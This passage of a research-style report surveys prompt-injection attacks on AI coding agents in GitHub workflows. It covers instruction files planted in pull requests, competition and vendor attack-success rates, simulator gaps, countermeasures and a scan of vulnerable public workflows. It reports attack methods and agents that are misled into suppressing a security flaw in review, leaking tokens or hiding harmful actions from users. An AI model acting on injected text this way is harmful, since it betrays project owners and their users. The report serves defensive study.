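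1. The outsider opens a pull request that includes a new instruction file. Nobody has merged it into the project.
2. GitHub starts the review job, which downloads the project as it would look after the merge. The agent needs this copy to review the change, and the copy includes the outsider's file.
3. The agent starts in that folder, finds the file and loads it as guidance from the project's owner.
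4. The agent then reviews the pull request under instructions that the pull request's author wrote.

The workflow inserts a pull request's description into the task as information about the change, and newer models have become fairly good at refusing commands there. But the harness presents an instruction file as coming from the owner, so the model has no similar reason to refuse commands in it. Anthropic's workflow component explicitly tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

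In one attack, the pull request adds a security check with a subtle flaw. Comparing secret tokens takes slightly longer when more characters match, so an attacker can work out a token by timing the responses. The instruction file contains a plausible note that a separate team reviews such comparisons and that the reviewer should not comment on them. Claude found the flaw without the file, but with it reported only unrelated issues. The attack needs no stolen key or suspicious command.

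Paired controls support the explanation. Isbarov and colleagues kept the model, workflow and instruction the same and changed only where the text appeared. They made 14 comparisons on the seven models that were vulnerable to the file attacks. In ten, the attack worked in the file but failed in the description, and in the other four it worked in both. For a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they also had a model rewrite each payload ten times. All the rewritten file attacks worked, and all the rewritten description attacks failed.

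The file attacks on Claude Code also worked on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Hugging Face. Stealing a key through the description worked in all five runs on Hugging Face but never on the other two platforms. The researchers suspect that the agent there gives the description the same authority as an instruction file, but they didn't confirm this.

The table counts the attacks that succeeded against each model. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline.

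| Model | Workflow | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Codex | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
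| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Gemini CLI | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each the newest model tested from its maker, resisted both file attacks. This suggests that newer models may be less vulnerable to such attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in both files.

GPT-5.4's resistance also looks weaker in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which used automated attacks. Hostile text in AGENTS.md led GPT-5.4 in Codex to take the attacker's intended action in more than 60% of cases. GitInject's two payloads may simply have been the wrong ones to use against it. In *AutoRedClaw*'s tests with standard injections, attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack,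 compared with 70% for Codex.

One of the Gemini attacks depends on a riskier setting. GitHub normally withholds a project's secret keys from jobs that an outsider's pull request starts. The researchers switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that makes the keys available, an option that Google documents with a security warning. An outsider could not have stolen the Gemini key without that change, but the attack on the reviewer's judgement doesn't require the change.

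### What five runs can establish

Every combination tested on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five, but five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an attack works with probability *p* on each run, it fails five times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. An attack that works 10% of the time would therefore fail all five runs in 59% of such experiments. Isbarov and colleagues calculate 95% intervals that allow a true success rate as high as 43.4% after five failures and as low as 56.6% after five successes.

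An attack with a 50% success rate gives five identical results only about 6% of the time, yet none of the more than 50 combinations in GitInject gave mixed results. Success rates near the middle must therefore have been rare among them. Low rates such as 5% or 10% are much harder to exclude, and they matter because an attacker can keep opening pull requests for free. At a 10% chance per attempt, they would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

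Five successes show that an attack route works in the configuration tested, but a tester would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. Even then, the result would apply only to the wording tested. AIShellJack has the opposite limitation because it ran each of its 314 payloads only once. It gives a good estimate of the average success rate but can't establish how reliable any particular payload is.

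### Attacks that simulated benchmarks miss

Developers often test agents in simulators, where a program intercepts the agent's commands and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulator benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) with real runs of the same attacks. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and task, and 14 succeeded on GitHub.

| Simulator | Real successes it missed (of 14) | Real failures it counted as successes (of 55) | Overall agreement |
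|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the better overall agreement found none of the real attacks. They scored well only because most attacks fail.

Simulators miss attacks because they lack a settings file that exists on GitHub. When a job downloads a project, GitHub's standard download step saves an access token in this file. An agent that follows the injected instruction finds the token on GitHub but finds nothing in a simulator, so the simulator records a failed attack. Simulators also record successful attacks that would fail in production, because they leave out real protections such as a sandbox that hides some keys from the agent and blocks connections to outside servers.

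These miss rates are not general error rates for the three benchmarks, which were not designed to reproduce GitHub's machines. Six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison relied on details specific to a real machine. A simulator that included those details would probably have a much lower miss rate.

Xie and colleagues also found that testing only with a benchmark's standard attack text can make a vulnerable product look safe. They adapted AgentDojo's standard text for use in a malicious tool, and it never worked on the older versions of the six products, but their own tailored attack worked on all of them.

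### Countermeasures and their cost

Isbarov and colleagues also tested several defences that a project can set up without waiting for a better model. They tried each one on five harmless review tasks and nine attacks delivered through pull requests.

| Countermeasure | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token with the downloaded project | 5 | 6 |
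| Restrict the commands the agent may run | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Ignore pull requests from people outside a trusted list | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, command and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 |
| The same three plus the trusted list | 3 | 0 |

Leaving out the token takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests, so every project can reasonably do it. It doesn't protect other keys, such as the API key that model usage is billed to. Restricting commands blocked the tested thefts of those keys too, but one of the harmless tasks needed the restricted commands.

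Neither measure helps when the attacker only wants a favourable review, because the agent doesn't have to run anything. Removing Markdown files stops the version of this attack that uses instruction files, since all three are in that format, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer. This defence may not keep working, because Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from another file format and Anthropic's component supports custom tools written as programs. A Markdown filter would miss both, though the researchers didn't test them as attack routes.

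The trusted list scores perfectly mainly because all nine attacks came from strangers. It denies strangers the service, so it doesn't suit a project that wants their contributions reviewed automatically. A maintainer can instead approve each job before it starts. This prevents the attack if the maintainer spots it, but once the maintainer approves a job, the agent reads the same hostile text with the same rights.

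Removing the agent's permission to merge did not stop any of the attacks from achieving their original aims. It does prevent a misled agent from merging bad code on its own, so a person still has a chance to notice the flaw. The usefulness scores are coarse because they are based on only five harmless tasks, and a drop from five to four could be a small loss or a serious one, depending on what the project needs.

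The trusted list was the only measure that stopped the attack that runs up the owner's bill. In this attack, a very long pull request makes the agent process a large amount of text several times. One such request cost the project $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 even when it refused.

### Why the experiments can't rank vendors by size

GitInject included only one smaller provider, Cline, and tested it with only three attacks, none of which used an instruction file. Text in an issue got Cline to list the owner's private repositories but not to reveal a GitHub token, and an attack meant to run up the owner's bill succeeded. The two issue attacks ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. All four attacks in the table above also succeeded against this model when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex workflow. Cline's example workflow had a weakness too, since anyone could start the agent by mentioning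 it in a comment, but the experiment can't separate the effect of Cline's design from that of the model.

A fair comparison would run the same model in products from both groups. The few results of this kind point in different directions:

- In AIShellJack, Microsoft's Copilot resisted better than Cursor with both shared models.
- In the newer versions that Xie and colleagues tested with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code did best at 0%. Cursor came close, at 10–20%, while Windsurf and Cline ranged from 50% to 100%.
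- In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks succeeded more often on OpenAI's Codex than on the open-source OpenCode when both ran GPT-5.4.

A broader comparison seems to favour large vendors. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, rated the risk of seven tools that connect to MCP servers. They rated Anthropic's two products low to medium, Google's Gemini CLI medium, Cursor and Continue medium to high, Cline high, and Langflow low to high depending on how people use it. However, these ratings are judgements based on published reports and product features, and a history of severe vulnerabilities raises a tool's risk rating. Like the audits, the ratings are therefore biased against closely examined products.

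Cursor's improvement shows that a smaller provider can build a strong defence into its harness. But none of these experiments includes enough products from very small teams to show whether those teams do the same.

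## Tests of the underlying models, and what a tool inherits from them

Many smaller providers rent a language model from a large vendor instead of training their own. Their tool sends text to the model and receives its answers through an API. The tool inherits whatever resistance to injected commands the vendor has trained into the model, but much of the vendor's other protection is in the vendor's own products.

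### Which protection comes with a rented model

Google DeepMind (2025) uses "model hardening" to mean training a model to resist prompt injection. An automated attacker generated injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and Google fine-tuned Gemini on them to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's original request. The resulting protection is part of the model, so everyone who uses that version gets it.

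Google also built defences around the model in its Gemini product, including classifiers that look for injected content, the removal of suspicious web addresses and requests for the user's confirmation. Anthropic also puts defences around its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, describes "prompt injection probes" that run in many of the company's products and inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

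Some vendors also filter API requests by default. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues asked vendors to turn these filters off so that the tests would cover only the models.

| Protection | Who supplies it | Does a tool that rents the model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to ignore injected instructions | Model maker | Yes, for the version it rents |
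| Filters on the API | Model maker | Depends on the vendor and the settings |
| Checks on what tools return | Harness maker | Only if it builds or buys them |
| Approval or blocking of actions | Harness maker | Only if it builds or buys them |
| Rules on which text counts as the owner's | Harness maker | No |
| Isolation from keys and networks | Harness maker and the project | No |

Rules about which text to trust can undo a model's training against prompt injection. In GitInject, several models refused a command in a pull request's description but obeyed the same command in an instruction file.

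### A public competition against 13 models

Dziemian works at Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Gray Swan ran the competition with a $40,000 prize pool and support from large AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

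Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. The participant could write one piece of outside text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

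Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main rounds, at least one attack on Opus 4.5 worked in 13 of 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1, at least one worked in every scenario tested. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its models did best, but participants saw only anonymised model names, in a different order for each person.

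Across all models, 2.51% of attempts succeeded in the 15 coding scenarios, compared with 4.82% where agents used other kinds of tools and 3.13% where they controlled a screen. The organisers suspect that their coding conversations, which they took from real sessions, resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, that resemblance may explain part of the lower rate for coding agents.

These rates can't be read as the chance that a real attack works, because the test design biases them in both directions. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which makes an attack easier. This is less artificial for agentic workflows than for most agents, because a public repository's workflow file often contains the prompt and the list of permitted tools. The requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about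 16% of attempts, and in about half of those its final answer was also judged to have hidden the attack. For Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful actions passed that judgement, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts rather than 0.5%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an automated job that nobody watches, because a key is still stolen even if the agent mentions the theft in a log.

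### Coding results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

For coding, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card also gives results for a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table lists the share of all attempts that succeeded. ("Thinking" means that the model writes out reasoning before it acts.)

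| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 0.42% | 84.94% | 17.00% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
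| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 0.20% | 40.30% | 37.51% |

The stronger attacker is a stress test, and Anthropic doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. But comparing the columns with and without probes gives the closest available measure of the protection a provider may lack when it rents a model. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut Opus 5's attack success rate by a factor of five but made little difference to Sonnet 5's. A provider that ran a model without the probes would have done best with Sonnet 5. With the probes on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of its 40 scenarios.

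Fable 5.1's scores mostly reflect the behavior of the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks passes suspicious requests to that model. In the earlier attacker's test without probes, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 resisted all 369 requests that it answered itself, and all 2,826 with the stronger attacker. These results may overstate its resistance, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, which may have been the most dangerous.

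The fallback also affects smaller providers. Fable 5.2 replaced 5.1 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but API customers have to configure the fallback themselves. Two tools that advertise Fable 5.2 may therefore respond differently to the same suspicious text.

In another test in the September card, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked on several models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. Without any protection specific to injection, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 was 1.0% overall and 0.3% in coding. Anthropic therefore reports both 0.3% after 15 attempts and 57% per attempt for the same product in the same kind of work. The main difference is that Shade had practised on the test scenarios, while the replayed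 attacks were a fixed collection.

In OpenAI's August 2026 update, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates are averages per attempt over several kinds of content, including emails, web pages and code repositories, so they don't measure coding alone or show whether the successes are spread evenly or come from a few weak scenarios. When the attacker typed the injection directly as the user, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time on Sol. The models are a generation older than the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

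A recent figure for Google comes from its competitor Anthropic. In the replay test, attackers had a 9.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate Anthropic lists for another company's model. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested these models through their public connections, which may include extra filters. In Google's own method, described in its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker knows nothing about the conversation, so an injection has to work across many different ones. The same model would probably score better under that rule than in Gray Swan's competition.

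A tool can also be unsafe even if its model scores well. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, built a working exploit that used injected text to run unauthorised code through Claude Code and Codex CLI while those tools were searching software for vulnerabilities. One of the models it used was Sonnet 5, the most resistant model in most columns of the table above.

### How a low rate adds up

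Take Opus 5 with thinking and probes, which the earlier attacker defeated in 0.39% of attempts, or about one in 256. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and none affected the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0039, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 18% |
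| 200 | 54% |

By this calculation, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario should have broken about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 11. The formula fails because the scenarios weren't equally difficult. All of the roughly 31 successes in 8,000 attempts were in those 11 scenarios.

The gap was much larger in a test of an older model, Opus 4.6, controlling a screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have got there after about eight. (In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.)

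When targets differ, the formula overstates the chance of breaking a randomly chosen one. This gives a project's owner little reassurance, because the owner doesn't know whether the project is more like the 29 scenarios that held or the 11 that broke.

An attack that has worked once also often works again. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally defeated, and for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. A low success rate per attempt therefore mostly measures how many tries an attacker needs to find a text that works. An attacker might need hundreds, but could make them in private, on a rented copy of the model, and then post only the successful text. If the target's harness resembled the one the attacker tested with, that text's chance of working would be nearer one in two than one in 256.

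An attack text that works on one product may also work on others. The organisers found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Providers that rent the same model probably share many of its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a text that works against one can try it on the others.

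### Small models and free choice

A project that labels hundreds of issues a day has good reason to use a cheap model. In the competition, the cheaper models in Anthropic's 4.5 generation were more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku, the smallest. But Haiku resisted attacks far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also did better than the older Nova 1 Premier.

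Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (*r* = −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The maker's training seems to matter more than the model's size or price. A provider can therefore find a cheap model that resists attacks well, but has to check injection results because it can't identify such a model from general benchmarks.

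Many tools let the user choose the model, and in the tests of Cline that choice largely determined whether the attack worked. In Gray Swan's replay test, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts ranged from 1.0% to about 53%, depending on the model.

Settings can also affect the results. Turning off thinking saves time and money, but it raised the stronger attacker's success rate on Sonnet 5 from 19% to 40%. On Opus 5 it lowered the rate slightly, so a harness maker can't know the effect on a given model without testing it.

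### Older versions

Developers often pin a tool to one version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly, but the tool then misses later improvements in training. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap exists because participants had developed some of the attacks against 2.5 Pro and none against 3 Pro. In an earlier Google comparison, reported by SecurityWeek, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its own text succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

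A pinned model can also become easier to attack without changing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that at launch, Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of being broken within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's replay test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The September card lists Opus 5 at 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks, which probably explain most of the rise. Smaller providers that quote a vendor's launch figure may be quoting one that is out of date.

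### Open-weight models

Instead of renting a model, a provider can also use an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the security news site The Record described a report by two US House committee chairs that lists the maker of Cursor among American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models.

The competition's open-weight models were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models. In the replay, 53% of the attacks worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, the highest share for any model. The share was 30% for Kimi K2 with thinking, 35% for Kimi K2 without it, and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The collection contained more attacks developed against weak models than against strong ones, which exaggerates the difference. But the 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. None of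 the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Meta's entry, SecAlign 70B, is an open-weight model trained specifically to resist injection. The organisers still collected 217 successful attacks against it, keeping no more than nine per scenario. They could find only 44 against Opus 4.5, so special training alone evidently didn't make Meta's model as resistant.

These are 2025 models, and newer open-weight ones may resist better. The scores also do not carry over to a coding model that a company has built by further training an open-weight model, since the extra training could strengthen or weaken the resistance. The company would have to test the finished model. If it also runs the model on its own servers, no vendor's API filter checks the requests.

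Large vendors also have better data for improving their models. Dziemian and colleagues gave the partner laboratories the complete attack data on their own models and on the open-weight ones. They gave the public 95 successful attacks on Qwen, chosen because those attacks worked on none of the closed models. A small provider can run the published test kit with its own attacks or ask Gray Swan for an evaluation on the full collection, but it can't train on the attacks that defeated the strongest models.

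## Scans of automated workflows in public repositories

Anyone can read the workflow files of a public GitHub project, so researchers can look for exploitable paths in thousands of real deployments without attacking them. These scans come closer to measuring how common such paths are than audits or laboratory tests do.

Aikido's PromptPwnd report of December 2025 was an early search of this kind. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, and maintainers can build these workflows from ready-made components, also called actions. Aikido found workflows besides the Gemini CLI labeller that gave a model both a stranger's text and powerful keys. Daelman lists four components that projects used in this way: Google's for Gemini CLI, Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenAI's for Codex, and GitHub's AI Inference.

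The report's best-known figure, at least five affected Fortune 500 companies, is hard to turn into a rate because Aikido doesn't name the companies or say how many it checked. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with affected companies. That is normal for unfixed flaws, but it means outsiders can't check the count. Five in 500 is 1%, but the true share could be much higher if Aikido checked only a few of the 500, or lower if some of the five had no exploitable path.

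Daelman compared the actions' default settings. The Claude Code and Codex actions normally run only for people with write access, but a project can switch this check off. With the check off in Claude Code, Aikido could almost always get it to leak a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow left the outsider's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. Codex has a second safeguard that limits the agent's rights on the machine, and Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the project has loosened both. AI Inference sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, and the model has no GitHub tools unless the project turns them on.

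### Agents with tools and scripts that trust a model

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the missing totals needed to calculate rates. They looked for two attack routes, both present in OpenAI's issue labeller. In the first, which they call prompt-to-agent, an outsider's text steers an agent that has tools. In the second, prompt-to-script, a later script acts on the model's answer as if the maintainers had written it, even if the model has no tools.

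GitHub's own template for summarising new issues had a serious prompt-to-script flaw:

1. Someone opens an issue, and the workflow puts its title and text into a prompt that asks for a short summary.
2. AI Inference returns the summary.
3. GitHub pastes the summary, between single quotation marks, into a shell command that posts it as a comment.
4. The shell reads the finished line. If the summary itself contains a single quotation mark, the quoted text ends there and the shell treats the rest as commands.

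The outsider only has to get the model to write a certain piece of text. Training a model to refuse dangerous tool calls doesn't help much here, because the model makes none. Even an ordinary apostrophe in a summary could break the command. The step that ran the command also held a GitHub token with permission to change issues.

An official Google example workflow had a milder flaw. It collected unsorted issues on a schedule and asked Gemini for a list of issue numbers and labels. The script that applied the labels checked that they were valid, but not that the numbers belonged to the issues Gemini had been given. A hostile issue could therefore change the labels on unrelated issues and pull requests.

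### How the analyser traces a path

Wang and colleagues collected 1,035 actions, nearly all from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace, and found 13,392 workflows that used at least one of them. They used a language model to extract from the documentation of 1,033 actions which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs a model writes, and which settings limit who can start the action. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They reviewed the most widely used actions entirely by hand.

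TaintAWI uses taint analysis, a standard technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. It marks every field an outsider can write, such as an issue's text or a branch name, and follows the marked text through variables, files and scripts, and across jobs. If the text reaches the prompt of an action with tools, TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-agent case. It also marks anything a model writes after reading marked text. If that output reaches an operation that changes something, such as a command that edits an issue, TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-script case.

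The program then drops every path that has an effective guard, such as a list of people allowed to start the job. A prompt instruction to ignore injections doesn't count as a guard, because the model reads it along with the hostile text.

TaintAWI assumes, without running any model, that an outsider's text can steer any model that reads it. Most of its results depend on this assumption. When the researchers switched off the rule that marks a model's answers as tainted, the program found only 103 of the 496 cases they eventually confirmed. In about half of the confirmed cases, the text passed through more than five points before reaching the dangerous operation, so the prompt alone may look harmless and maintainers might overlook the problem.

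Finally, the researchers read all 519 reports. They confirmed a report if an outsider could exploit the workflow under their assumptions, and rejected 23 as false alarms.

### From 13,392 workflows to 496 cases

| Stage | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one of the collected actions | 13,392 | 100% |
| Have a path for an outsider's text, before guards | 881 | 6.6% |
| Have no effective guard on the path | 519 | 3.9% |
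| Confirmed by the researchers | 496 | 3.7% |

The confirmed cases were in 440 repositories, 4.1% of the 10,792 in the collection. TaintAWI detected no path in most workflows. The researchers confirmed that an outsider could use 56% of the 881 paths it did detect.

The 3.7% is probably too low for workflows that run a language model. Despite the marketplace's label, 301 of the 1,033 actions turned out not to use one, and Wang and colleagues seem to have kept the workflows built on them in the total. The ten most widely used actions all use a model and account for 7,258 workflows according to the paper's text, or 7,858 according to the sum of its table. Even if none of the remaining workflows ran a model, the rate would be 6–7%, so 3.7% is too low by at most a factor of about two.

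An outsider's text reached an agent with tools in 103 workflows (0.8% of the total) and reached a script through a model's answer in 419 (3.1%). Both happened in 26 workflows. The lower figure is more relevant to the risk of a hijacked coding agent. In 429 of the 496 workflows where either happened, the text came from the title or body of an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account can write on most public projects.

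Prevalence estimates depend heavily on the scanner. Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows, including the detection rules that Aikido had released with PromptPwnd. Aikido's rules flagged 1,658 workflows (12%), including only 73 of the 496 confirmed cases. This comparison favours TaintAWI, because all the confirmed cases came from its own reports. The five tools' raw alert counts ranged from 519 to 2,079, so using them to measure prevalence would give rates from 4% to 16%.

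### Why one GitHub component accounts for most cases

AI Inference accounts for 393 of the confirmed cases, or 79%. The paper gives both the number of workflows and the number of confirmed cases for five actions, so their rates can be compared.

| Action | Publisher | Built-in check on who starts it | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Inference | GitHub | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
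| run-gemini-cli | Google | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | Anthropic | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action | OpenAI | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action | Anthropic | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.25% |

Only 6% of the workflows used AI Inference, so heavy use can't explain the result. The most popular action, Anthropic's claude-code-action, appeared in 39% of the workflows but accounted for fewer than 3% of the cases.

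Copied examples explain some of TaintAWI's 519 reports. Of these, 93 were workflows that reused the old version of GitHub's summary template, equivalent to about a quarter of the AI Inference cases. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the command in a variable, so the shell no longer treats the summary as part of the command. But the correction doesn't change existing copies, because a copied template is the project's own file. A fix inside an action spreads more easily, because a workflow that refers to a major version, such as "v1", normally gets the publisher's updates automatically.

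GitHub (2025) also encourages people to adapt AI Inference, calling it "a reference workflow template" in an announcement of two related actions. Those actions use the workflow's existing GitHub token and need no separate API key. A GitHub tutorial teaches maintainers to call a model and use the result in a GitHub command, though its release-notes example runs only after someone merges the pull request. A standalone example without that condition is easy to write and would look much the same.

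The type of project may also matter. Maintainers replied about 26 of the workflows the researchers reported, and 19 of those 26 used AI Inference. Eleven of the 19 were in repositories with fewer than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity), compared with two of the other seven. The group is small and self-selected, and it includes large projects, such as a testing guide with 12,811 stars from the security organisation OWASP.

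The task each tool is given is probably just as important. People often use AI Inference to summarise or sort new issues, so it reads strangers' text and then posts or changes something. Many projects run Claude Code only when a maintainer invokes it. The study can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the missing check and the copied examples, but all three are more plausible explanations than the number of users.

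### Who may start the agent

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions (2%) had an explicit setting that controls who may start them. The share was still only 3% among actions that use a model. Just two of the ten most widely used actions, claude-code-action and codex-action, had such a setting, but more than 40% of the workflows used one of them.

Anthropic's two actions are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both run Claude Code, but only claude-code-action checks who started it, and the action without the check had a rate about 35 times higher. Some of this difference may come from the users, since a maintainer who wants to process strangers' issues automatically has a reason to choose the action without the check. The rate for claude-code-action may also be low partly because Claude can fetch comments with its own tools, which TaintAWI may not detect.

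Maintainers rarely add an effective guard when an action lacks one. A setting of the action itself blocked outsiders in 335 of the 881 workflows with a path. Maintainers had written an effective guard in only 27 (5%) of the other 546. Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should restrict access by default and make projects opt in to requests from strangers. The figures support this conclusion. A default applies even if a maintainer has never thought about injection or read the documentation.

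Of the 496 cases, 471 (95%) involved the five actions in the table, all from large vendors. Mostly volunteers and small companies configured these workflows, but GitHub, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI had supplied the actions and sometimes the vulnerable example too. After Wang and colleagues reported the problem in Google's example, Google corrected the example and added their concern about access controls to its security guidelines.

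### What "exploitable" means in this study

The researchers judged exploitability by reading workflows, not by attacking the projects, and a live attack on some of the 496 would fail. GitInject, which ran attacks on GitHub, found that newer models usually refused commands in an issue or a pull request's description. Some of the 103 agent cases are therefore probably safe, at least against simple attacks. Attacks on the script cases depend less on the model obeying a command, because a misleading label or summary may be enough.

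The possible harm also varies. By the paper's classification, 307 cases involved running a command or tool, and 391 involved changing something on GitHub, such as a label or comment (many did both). The other 189 cases involved no command or tool execution, and in some of these the worst result may be a wrong label. The two research groups also disagree on which workflows to count. Wang and colleagues include OpenAI's issue labeller, which let anyone start Codex, while Daelman would want to know whether OpenAI had loosened the second safeguard too. An attack path that looks minor can still lead to something worse, as in the compromise of Cline's release process, which began with an injected issue.

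Some of the workflows may never run. Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. Wang and colleagues prioritized disclosing the 187 of these whose repositories had at least one star or one successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither, so nearly half of the new cases may be abandoned experiments. The researchers cite the affected repositories' combined 421,098 stars as a sign of active use, but OpenAI's Codex repository alone has 75,373 of them.

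Maintainers' responses give some independent support for the researchers' judgement. Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the other 85. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. Agreement among those who responded was high, but maintainers who thought a report was wrong may have ignored it.

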